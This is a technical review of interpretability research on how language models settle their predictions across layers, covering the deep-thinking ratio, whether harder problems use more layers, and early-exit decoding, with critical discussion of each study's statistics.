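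Kim and colleagues also found that the delay was larger on datasets where a model did better. They suggest that more competent models may adapt their processing more to uncertainty. But the trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models, narrowly missed significance in a third, and did not appear in the two largest. Lucky guesses could also produce this trend. A model that answers at random still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and those questions are no easier for it than the ones it gets wrong, so there is no reason to expect a delay. As accuracy rises, guesses make up a smaller share of the right answers, so the delay between right and wrong answers can be larger.

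A study with a different lens also found a nearly fixed layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens on four models and four datasets, with 100 questions from each. At every layer they ranked the answer options and averaged the rank of the option that the model would eventually choose. They then looked for the layer at which this average improved most:

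| Model | Layers | Layer of the largest jump |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 on three datasets, 23 on SuperGPQA |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 on all four |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 on all four |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 on three datasets, 33 on SuperGPQA |

Llama's later jump on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, may not be an effect of difficulty. Llama got only 32% of these questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning it on similar questions moved the jump back to layer 18.

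Because this method gives one layer per dataset, it gives little information about individual questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the option that Llama eventually chose had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18. Since the worst possible rank is 4, another option must still have ranked above it on at least 32% of the questions.

The multiple-choice format may partly explain why the layer is so stable. A model has to work out the answer and also find the letter that stands for it. If one part of the network always handles the letters, they will appear at about the same layer whether the answer was ready early or late. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal similarly suggest that later layers specialise in choosing among the options. The jump came at the same layer with three, four or five options, and when numerals replaced the letters. When Qwen wrote out solutions to maths word problems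 instead, its top token still tended to stabilise around layer 25, but the jump was less clear.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues used settling depth to study whole chains of thought. They call a token a deep-thinking token if it settles at or beyond a relative depth $\rho$ of 0.85. In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens among all $T$ tokens of a response:

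$$\text{DTR} = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } c_t \ge \lceil \rho L \rceil}{T}$$

In the paper's illustration, predictions of words such as "and" and "is" often settle in fairly early layers, while predictions of the numbers after an equals sign settle late. The proposed interpretation is that predictions settle late for the tokens that require the most work from the model.

They tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort each, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three sets of competition maths problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each variant answered every question 25 times. For each of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, the researchers sorted the responses by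 their ratio into five equal groups and correlated the groups' ratios with their accuracy. They did the same for other measures:

| Measure | Mean correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty (distance of the predictions from uniform) | 0.605 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Log-probability | 0.527 |
| Length of the response | −0.594 |

The correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations. The larger of the two exceptions was −0.657, for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024.

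Correlations over five groups look much stronger than correlations over single responses because they measure how steadily accuracy rises from group to group and hardly depend on how much it rises. If the five groups have accuracies of 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, the points lie on a straight line, so the correlation over groups is 1. Across single responses, the correlation between a response's group and whether it is right is only 0.03. With accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation over groups is still 1, while the one over single responses is 0.29. The deep-thinking ratio's correlation of 0.687 therefore can't be compared with the 0.23 from Kim and colleagues, who correlated single answers.

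With only five points, a correlation can also be high by chance. A measure unrelated to accuracy would produce a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 in about 39% of such comparisons, so a high value for one model on one benchmark is weak evidence. Chance is an unlikely explanation for 30 positive results out of 32, even though many of the combinations share a model or a set of questions.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) shows that the drop in accuracy on long responses can vary greatly between models. It sorted responses to MATH-500, another set of competition problems, into ten groups by length. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.1% in the best group to 24.4% in the longest. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy in the longest group was 84.4%, only a few points below the best. Yet on the four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used,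 the same Qwen model has correlations between length and accuracy of −0.63 to −0.95. The questions differ, but a correlation of −0.95 over five groups can occur whether accuracy falls steeply or by only a few points.

### How much of it is length?

According to a plain-language summary of *Think Deep, Not Just Long* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, the deep-thinking ratio tracks correct answers "far more reliably than output length does". This advantage depends heavily on one model variant, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Shorter responses were more accurate in 29 of the 32 combinations, and all three exceptions come from that variant. Without it, the mean correlation with accuracy is 0.75 for shortness and 0.68 for the deep-thinking ratio.

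The two measures are also connected, because adding tokens that settle early lowers a response's ratio. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a wrong response to a geometry problem has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, while a right response to the same problem has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong response therefore contains about 3,850 late-settling, or "deep-thinking", tokens, more than five times the roughly 710 in the right one.

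Repetition could produce this pattern. In the illustration from Chen and colleagues, the answer "13" emerges at earlier layers once it has appeared in the text. A model that is stuck and keeps repeating the same numbers would therefore write many tokens that settle early. Its low ratio would reflect this repetition, and wouldn't show that deeper processing of each token leads to better answers.

The relationship reverses between levels of reasoning effort. At higher effort, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate but had a lower deep-thinking ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its work over more tokens and needs less revision for each. They caution that the ratio may not be comparable between models or between modes of the same model.

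The result also depends on the distance measure. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation with accuracy was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.698 with the KL divergence. On HMMT 2025, the correlations were 0.895 and 0.409, respectively. The paper attributes the difference to the KL divergence's numerical instability. That is plausible, but a result that changes sign with the distance measure needs independent replication.

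### Why the two results differ

The most likely reason is that the two studies measure different tokens. Kim and colleagues measure the layer at which the answer letter settles. In a chain of thought, the answer is a few tokens out of thousands, so its settling depth has almost no effect on the deep-thinking ratio. Both results could hold for the same response. A model might settle on several numbers in late layers while working through a problem, then settle in an early layer on the final answer, which it only has to copy from its own text.

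It is less clear that late-settling tokens, also called deep-thinking tokens, mark the hard steps. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, computed them for three smaller reasoning models on maths, code, logic and common-sense problems. Between 46% and 76% of all tokens qualified, and the most typical ones were spaces, punctuation and words such as "the". They conclude that the measure "fires on too many tokens" to be informative by itself.

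Their method differed from that of Chen and colleagues. They used the strict rule, which requires the divergence to stay below 0.5 and can only make settling later. They also applied the model's final normalisation before reading each layer, a step missing from the formula that Chen and colleagues give. Still, the kinds of token they found to settle late are hard to reconcile with the idea that late settling means hard thinking. Function words often compete with many alternatives, so late changes in confidence may delay their settling.

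Yauw and colleagues also looked for tokens whose final hidden states were unusually informative about the correct answer. Across models and subjects, 63% to 94% of these tokens settled late, but so did about half to three quarters of all tokens, which makes the finding weaker. Their results cast doubt on what the ratio means, but they didn't test whether it predicts accuracy. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, likewise found that tokens settle late in most of six open models, which suggests that late settling is common and not specific to difficult steps.

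The studies also used different lenses, but this probably matters less. Predictions usually become readable later with the logit lens than with the tuned lens, by one to two layers in the middle of the 12-layer model that *Darkness Visible* (2026) examined. A lag like this makes all predictions appear to settle later. It would reverse the link between settling and errors only if it were larger for right answers than for wrong ones. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also used the logit lens, as Chen and colleagues did, but their results resemble those of Kim and colleagues.

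The type of model may matter more. Kim and colleagues tested models that answer at once, while Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) compared the two types using a different measure: how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next, with more weight on the layers that change a token's state most. In reasoning models, this movement was larger in correct responses than in incorrect ones, especially on maths and science questions. The gap was smaller in models without reasoning training, and on subjects that rely more on recall, such as history and law.

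The study avoids two weaknesses in the evaluation of the deep-thinking ratio by scoring single responses with AUROC and checking for the effect of length. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, its measure still predicted correctness among responses of similar length. The measure has nothing to do with settling, so this result doesn't confirm the deep-thinking ratio, but it does show that a measure of activity inside a reasoning model can correlate with correct answers for reasons other than length.

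Neither of the two conflicting results separates the effect of a hard question from the effect of a bad attempt. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses per question but sorted the responses to all questions together, so the groups with high ratios may contain more of the easy questions. Correctness probes can have the same weakness. Those in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) relied substantially on properties of the question, such as its difficulty.

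The best evidence that the deep-thinking ratio also works among responses to the same question comes from Think@n, a method from Chen and colleagues. For each question, it ranks 48 responses by the ratio of their first 50 tokens, finishes only the top half, and takes a majority vote among them. Across two models and four benchmarks, it was at least as accurate as a vote among all 48 responses, with gains of up to 3.4 percentage points. It also halved the computation, but so would dropping half the responses at random. The gains are small. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, GPT-OSS-120B improved from 92.7% to 94.7%, or by less than one problem. Choosing responses by self-certainty instead gave only 87.3% there, though it did better than the ratio on GPQA-Diamond.

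It is also odd that the first 50 tokens were enough. The ratio computed from them gave 94.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 94.0% from the full response. A model usually spends those tokens restating the problem, so their ratio can't reflect extra work on the decisive steps.

Kim and colleagues took only one answer to each question, so they could not compare answers to the same question. Their correlation could arise entirely because predictions settle later on hard questions and hard questions produce more errors, even if a right and a wrong answer to the same question would settle at the same layer. To test that, researchers have to vary the difficulty themselves and see whether the settling layer changes.

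## Whether harder problems use more layers

Studies that vary task difficulty have reached different conclusions about whether models use more layers on harder problems. Two studies that summarised layer activity over whole answers found no such effect. Studies that followed single predictions through the layers often found that easier predictions appeared in earlier layers.

A model can use more layers by starting earlier or by finishing later. Suppose it starts combining facts at layer 12 on an easy problem and at layer 8 on a hard one, and finishes at layer 20 on both. It uses more layers on the hard problem, but its answer doesn't become readable any later.

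### Evidence for a fixed depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They first compared the size of each layer's update $u_\ell$ (what its attention and MLP add together) with the size of the state it is added to:

$$\text{contribution}_\ell = \frac{\|u_\ell\|}{\|h_{\ell-1}\|}$$

On ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, this ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. The updates changed direction at about the same point. In much of the first half they pointed partly against the existing state, which erases some of it, while in the second half they pointed partly along it, which strengthens it.

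A small update can still be important, so the researchers also skipped layers. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer $s$, and compared the updates that each later layer $\ell$ made in the two runs ($u_\ell$ and $\bar{u}_\ell$):

$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } \ell = \frac{\|u_\ell - \bar{u}_\ell\|}{\|u_\ell\|}$$

The effect of skipping layer $s$ on layer $\ell$ is 0 if layer $\ell$ does exactly the same thing with or without layer $s$. In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect only on tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute intermediate results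 for later tokens to reuse.

To test for an effect of difficulty, they condensed these measurements into a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

Here $e_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s average effect on later layers at later tokens. With four layers, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, and effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 3. The score should therefore rise with difficulty if harder problems depend more on late layers. The researchers calculated it for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for MQuAKE questions that require chaining different numbers of facts. With 20 examples per level, they found no increase on either dataset in Llama or Qwen 3 models.

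The researchers also tested individual problems by replacing one token's state at one layer with an uninformative average state. If the output stays the same, the later layers no longer use that token's information. If a model solves an arithmetic problem step by step across its layers, the numbers used in the last step should matter until a later layer than those used in the first. In Llama, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and then hardly at all.

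Transformers can learn to use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. Csordás and colleagues saw this in small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic, although they judged it by inspecting four examples. Finetuning a pretrained Llama model on similar problems had only a marginal effect.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested 12 models from the Qwen2.5 family and its derivatives, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three tasks: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday description), GSM8K, and the much harder AIME 2024. For each model and task, they used three definitions to estimate the "effective depth", the layer at which a model switches from building up a prediction to refining it. The table gives averages over the 12 models, as relative depths calculated from the paper's results.

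| Definition of effective depth | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates start to strengthen the existing state | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Overlap with the final top five tokens exceeds 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The paper concludes that models don't use more layers on harder tasks. In the first row, the switch came later on AIME than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models and earlier in none, but this probably reflects the type of task rather than its difficulty. Between GSM8K and AIME, which are both maths but differ greatly in difficulty, the switch came later on AIME in three models and earlier in four.

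The low value of 0.80 in the second row is due to one model, whose effective depth was layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME. Without that model, the GSM8K average is 0.87. The paper acknowledges that its two logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang also found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought had no greater effective depth than the original models. They suggest that the trained models reason better because they write more, not because they process each token more deeply.

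According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), studies using different methods agree that models use their depth inefficiently, with many layers redundant or making only incremental changes. However, a model could still need these layers for the occasional hard problem, even if they contribute little on average.

### Easier predictions that appear earlier

Gupta and colleagues argue that models adjust how many layers they use to the complexity of the prediction. They used the tuned lens on four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each.

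On multiple-choice questions, the researchers found two phases. The valid options, such as the letters A to D, reached the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network, and the model chose between them in the remaining layers. To check this without a lens, they used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They took the state from just before the model labeled a text's sentiment as positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was at an early layer, but at later layers it answered "positive" or "negative", although neither made sense for the question.

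The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options at the top, except in Llama3-8B, where the lens placed the change too late. In that model's middle layers, "neutral" ranked among the top candidates for sentiment although it wasn't an option. The patching results confirm that the type of answer is already fixed by the time a certain layer is reached. They don't show whether hard questions take more layers than easy ones, because the two phases occur on every question.

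The other comparisons involve different kinds of tokens. For each one, the researchers recorded the first layer at which the token that the model eventually produced ranked first:

| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | about 20 | about 20 |
| Fact with a one-token answer | about 15 | about 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | about 25 | about 25 |

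Later tokens of a factual answer became the top-ranked prediction at earlier layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of a three-token answer such as "New York City" first ranked top at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. This makes sense, since "City" is easy to guess once "New York" is in the text.

The early appearance of "the" is weaker evidence that easy predictions need less computation. The tuned lens's default guess in early layers is a very common word, so it is already right whenever the final prediction is that word. Gupta and colleagues found a similar ordering when they recorded the layer from which a token remained the top prediction, but a correct default guess can also remain on top from an early layer.

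The comparison between short and long factual answers may also be confounded by familiarity, because tokenizers tend to split rare names into more pieces, so longer answers may be less familiar facts. The gap between short and long answers also disappeared when the models answered incorrectly. The comparison between tokens within an answer is more convincing, because even in wrong answers the first token appeared in a later layer than the last one.

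### A test with family stories

Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly. They generated 100 stories for each chain length from two to ten family relations. Each story stops just before the answer, as in "Ann has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister called Cara. Therefore, Cara is Ann's". The answer is always one of 14 single-token words, so the model can't work it out in writing. They applied the logit lens to the last token of each story in pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters.

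In every model, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network. At that point the lens gave high probability to words such as "daughter" and "nephew", but not necessarily to the right one. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models.

In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both the accuracy of the top prediction and the total probability of family words began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most smaller models, they began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths. But the smaller models were poor at the task, so they may not have been doing any multi-step reasoning that a longer story could delay.

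Readers can easily misjudge from such curves where accuracy begins to rise. Suppose accuracy climbs steadily from zero at layer 20 to 90% on short stories and 30% on long ones at layer 24. It passes 15% at layer 20.7 on the short stories and at layer 22 on the long ones, although both curves start and finish rising at the same layers. The probability of family words is a useful second measure, because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. However, the extra text in longer stories could itself affect how early the model identifies the kind of word it needs.

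To find out when the model combines the relations, the researchers turned to patching. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle", and kept the cases in which this changed the model's answer. They then ran the changed story again with one token's state at one layer replaced by its state from the original story. The recovery score measures how far this brings back the original answer:

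$$\text{recovery} = \max\left(0, \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

$D$ is the original answer's score minus the new answer's score. If $D$ is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after patching, the recovery is 0.5. If patching the changed word stops working after layer 10, the information in that word has already moved to other tokens. If patching the last token works fully from layer 20 on, all the information about the changed word has reached the last token by layer 20.

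In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers and, on average, began to reach the last token at earlier layers too. The models therefore seem to use more layers partly by starting sooner. But the earlier arrival at the last token did not appear in stories with more varied relations, and there were at most 30 stories for each combination of model and length.

Curth and colleagues also finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They trained some of the models with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to selected weights, here the attention weights. These models learned the task, but their answers became readable at about the same layer for every story length. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, answers for longer stories became readable at later layers, especially in the larger models.

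Full finetuning raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text (roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between) from 14 to over 1,000, so the model could no longer produce ordinary text. The fully finetuned models also did worse on stories longer than those in their training data, while the LoRA models did well on them. Curth and colleagues suggest that a fully finetuned model may already use all its layers on the lengths it has seen, leaving none for longer stories. A general-purpose model, by contrast, needs some of its layers for other work, such as assembling tokens into words, which limits how far it can adapt.

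### What people find hard

Other researchers have compared a model's layers with human difficulty. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 18 language models on questions such as the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield, although many people think of Chicago. They applied the logit lens at every layer and calculated several measures, including:

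- the sum of the entropies at all layers, $\sum_\ell H(p_\ell)$
- the layer at which entropy drops the most
- the "time to decision", which is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead of the tempting wrong one

The two entropy measures capture different things. A model whose entropy is 6, 6, 2 and 1 bits at four layers has the same sum as one with 6, 4, 3 and 2 bits, but its largest drop comes between layers 2 and 3 instead of between layers 1 and 2.

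Models generally needed more layers to settle on an answer when there was a tempting wrong one. On questions about capitals, OLMo-2 13B favoured the wrong city in its middle layers before switching to the right one. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one throughout.

The researchers then tried to predict how people performed on four text tasks: recalling capitals, choosing between two cities, sorting animals into categories and judging logical arguments. The human data included accuracy, response times, deleted characters and mouse movements. The baseline prediction used the model's final-layer entropy and its final confidence in the right answer. Adding a measure taken across the layers often improved the prediction. On average, the entropy-based uncertainty measures explained more of the variation in response times and other signs of effort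 than in accuracy. In image recognition, which the study tested with two vision models, they explained more of the variation in accuracy than in signs of effort.

The strength of these links varied widely, and many combinations of model, measure and task explained almost none of the human variation. The paper also counts any log Bayes factor above zero as an improvement, though a value just above zero is very weak evidence. Time to decision takes its maximum value when the model never ranks the right answer first, so it can predict human difficulty just because people and models get the same questions wrong. The baseline should account for much of that. Larger models did not always match people better, and on the animal task they matched them less well.

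Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, isolated the effect of depth more carefully. They used the tuned lens to calculate a word's surprisal (its negative log-probability) at each layer, starting from the input embedding. Its resolution depth is the average relative depth at which the surprisal $s$ changes, weighted by the size of each change:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i} v_i \, |s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac{1}{2}}{L}$$

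In a model with four layers, changes of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a resolution depth of 0.34, and reversing their order gives 0.66. The researchers tested ten models on about 82,000 words with human reading times. People read words that resolved later more slowly than equally surprising words that resolved earlier.

Resolution depth improved the prediction of reading times only very slightly, by 0.00026 nats per word. This raised the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual reading time by about 0.03%. The gain was about a third of the gain from final-layer entropy, and it varied between the eight datasets. When the datasets were treated as a sample of possible datasets, the average gain was not statistically significant. The gain did clearly exceed the result after shuffling the order of the layers, so some of the information does lie in the depth.

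*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a much larger figure for a 24-layer vision model. In an odd-one-out task, the layer at which the model settled on the right choice had a correlation of 0.80 with human reaction times, and each additional layer corresponded to about 31 milliseconds more reaction time. However, the reported statistics imply that this correlation was calculated over 19 group averages. As with the deep-thinking ratio, the link would be much weaker for single trials.

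### Why the results conflict

Curth and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. Averaging can hide a shift. If a solution has 500 tokens and a harder problem delays 20 of them by four layers, the average moves by only 0.16 layers. Averaging could well explain why Hu, Zhou and Zhang found nothing with the logit lens. It explains the depth score results less convincingly, because Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect on any later token to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally.

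A different weakness of the depth score is that it counts only effects on later tokens. If a model needs layers 50 to 60 to work out a one-word answer, that work changes the prediction at the current token. A lens applied to that token would detect the change, but the depth score would hardly reflect it.

The choice of measure also mattered in a further analysis by Curth and colleagues, who calculated the size and direction of each layer's update on their own family stories. In pretrained models, the differences between short and long stories were small and inconsistent across model families, even at the last token alone. So even with a well-controlled task and a single token, these measures did not reveal what the lens had shown in the larger models. They can detect a strong effect, since in almost all the finetuned models the updates added more new information on longer stories, but they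 may be too coarse for the weaker effect in pretrained models.

The answer also depends on how difficulty is defined. HellaSwag and AIME differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty. The number of facts in an MQuAKE question is a cleaner measure, but a model may not need an extra step for each extra fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting hidden states into a different prompt and checking which names the model then generated. In Llama3-8B, the final answer first became readable at the last token around layer 10 for questions that chain two facts, but around layer 4 for those that chain three or four. On four-fact questions, the final answer became readable at the last token at an earlier layer than the first intermediate fact did at the question's subject.

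The paper's explanation is that early layers recall many associated facts at once and later layers pick out the relevant one. Its results include only questions the model answered correctly, and the long questions among them may be those with the strongest shortcuts. Text generated from early layers is also noisy, but after filtering, the answer still appeared early on four-fact questions. If models often answer MQuAKE questions by association, there is little reason to expect longer chains to use more layers. Such shortcuts are less useful in the family stories, because the model can't recall how made-up characters are related and has to combine the relations in the text.

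Model size explains little of the conflict, because similar models gave both results. Llama 3.1 8B showed no increase in depth score on harder questions, yet its answers to short family stories became readable in earlier layers than its answers to long ones. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on the stories, while two closely related models showed no consistent trend from HellaSwag to AIME. Size matters mainly because a model has to be capable enough to attempt the steps.

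Most likely, difficulty can delay a readable answer by several layers when a capable model has to combine new information without writing out intermediate steps. This delay could explain part of the weak link Kim and colleagues found between settling on an answer in later layers and getting it wrong.

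## Stopping at a middle layer when confidence is high

Early exit puts middle-layer confidence to practical use. The system reads a prediction partway through the network and, if the confidence is high enough, outputs it without running the remaining layers. If the confidence is unreliable, the output gets worse, so early exit is also a test of how far one can trust a middle layer. (Work on ending a chain of thought early, such as *TERMINATOR* (2026), often uses the same name, but it saves tokens and not layers.)

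### The exit rule

For each new token, the system repeats three steps:

1. Run the next layer, or the next few.
2. Compute a confidence score $c_\ell$ from the hidden state.
3. If $c_\ell$ is at least the threshold $\lambda$, output this layer's top token and stop. Otherwise continue.

If no layer passes the test, the last layer decides. Suppose a 32-layer model is writing "Pamuk was born in the city of Istanbul", checks its top probability every eight layers, and uses a threshold of 0.9. The numbers are invented:

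| Next token | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 0.55 | 0.96 | not run | not run |
| "Istanbul" | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The model outputs "of" after 16 layers and needs all 32 for "Istanbul", so it saves a quarter of the computation on these two tokens.

Stopping early means the model never computes some of the states that later predictions use. When the model predicts "Istanbul", its upper layers attend to earlier positions, but it stopped at layer 16 when it predicted "of", so that position has no states above layer 16. The usual fix is to copy the layer-16 state into the skipped layers, which introduces some error.

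### Three confidence scores

Many early-exit language models are classifiers, which label a text and don't write one. *DE³-BERT* (2024) counts *DeeBERT* (2020) among the pioneers, which stopped once the entropy or the top label's probability showed enough confidence. In generated text, a bad exit can also spoil the tokens that follow. Elbayad and colleagues had already used early exit for machine translation when Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, added a way to limit the loss of quality over a whole text. They used T5, an older Google model, in a version with eight decoder layers, and trained it to predict the next token from every layer. They compared three scores:

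- the gap between the two highest probabilities, so 0.80 and 0.12 give a score of 0.68
- the cosine similarity between the current hidden state and the previous layer's, on the theory that a state that has stopped changing is finished
- the output of a small linear classifier, trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the final one

To set the threshold, the researchers first choose a tolerance $\delta$ for how much the early-exit text may differ from the full model's text on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then try thresholds from strict to lenient on $n$ calibration prompts. If the average difference at some threshold is $\hat{E}$, below $\delta$, then the chance of seeing a value this low when the true average exceeds $\delta$ is at most

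$$p = e^{-2n(\delta - \hat{E})^2}$$

With 500 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, an average difference of 0.04 gives $p = 0.03$, which passes a 5% test. A difference of 0.07 gives $p = 0.41$, which fails, so the search stops and keeps the previous threshold. Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter bound. The procedure guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the average difference over similar prompts is within the tolerance, but a single answer can still differ completely from the full model's.

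With a tolerance of 0.1, the average number of decoder layers per token and the estimated speedup were:

| Score | News summaries | English–French translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 5.73 (1.41×) | 3.35 (2.01×) | 1.65 (1.63×) |
| State similarity | 8.00 (1.00×) | 7.68 (1.00×) | 2.00 (1.68×) |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 (1.42×) | 5.50 (2.05×) | 2.59 (1.10×) |

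The probability gap used the fewest layers on all three tasks. The classifier used more layers but sometimes gave a similar speedup, because it takes much less computation. With a tolerance of 0.25, the largest speedup was 2.83×, on translation.

A perfect rule, which exits at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's, would have needed only 1.2 to 1.5 layers. So in this model the right token was usually available long before it could be confirmed using any of the scores. The perfect rule makes the early layers look somewhat better than they are, since it also counts lucky guesses, but the difference between 1.5 layers and 5.73 on summaries is large.

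### Right early, wrong at the end

A middle layer can also be right when the final layer is wrong. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, measured how often this happens in image classifiers by attaching six small classifiers at different depths. The final layer of one network, VGG-16, correctly labelled 59% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a set with 200 classes. For 75% of the images, at least one of the seven predictions, counting the final one, was right. Across the networks and datasets in the study, up to half of the images that the final layer got wrong had been labelled correctly at an earlier layer. Some of this difference arises because seven predictions have more chances to include the right label than one does, so not all of it shows that later layers lost correct information.

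Early exit recovered little of the accuracy lost when correct early predictions later turned into errors. At the best threshold, the unmodified VGG-16's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.4%. These early predictions had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so they rarely passed the threshold. Their low confidence gave no sign that the network's early answer was better than its final one.

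Disagreement between layers was a better sign of error than final confidence. Kaya and colleagues measured it by adding up the distances between the final prediction and each earlier one. Compared with the average correct prediction, only 5.5% of VGG-16's errors had less disagreement, while 24% had higher final confidence.

*Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) found that in language models without fine-tuning, accuracy on text classification usually peaks about halfway through the network and then declines slightly. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. When an image conflicted with the model's prior expectations, answers from the final layers were closer to those expectations than answers from layer 20. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses early exits to limit the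 harm from misleading text in the prompt, which is similar to the false examples that Halawi and colleagues studied.

### Models that nobody trained to exit early

Most current models learn to predict only from their last layer. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested whether such models can still stop early. They let each model exit once a layer's token scores were similar enough to the final layer's, which a real system could not know in advance, and allowed accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points. Even so, the models could skip very few layers:

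| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The paper concludes that newer models offer less room for early exit, though GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest, skipped the most. These figures are not an upper bound, although the paper presents them as one. The test requires all of a layer's scores to resemble the final ones, while an exit only needs the right top token. The test also applies the unmodified output step to middle layers, as the logit lens does.

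A middle layer's scores are nearly useless without a trained correction, but the model itself does not need retraining. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, compared ways of reading layer 12 of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. An early token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most likely candidates, which together hold 90% of the probability. With the unmodified output step, 0.3% to 1.4% of early tokens were acceptable, depending on the kind of text. With a trained correction like the tuned lens, 61% to 78% were. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, also found that with suitable exit layers, more than half of the tokens that Llama 3.2 1B generated on GSM8K could in theory exit early.

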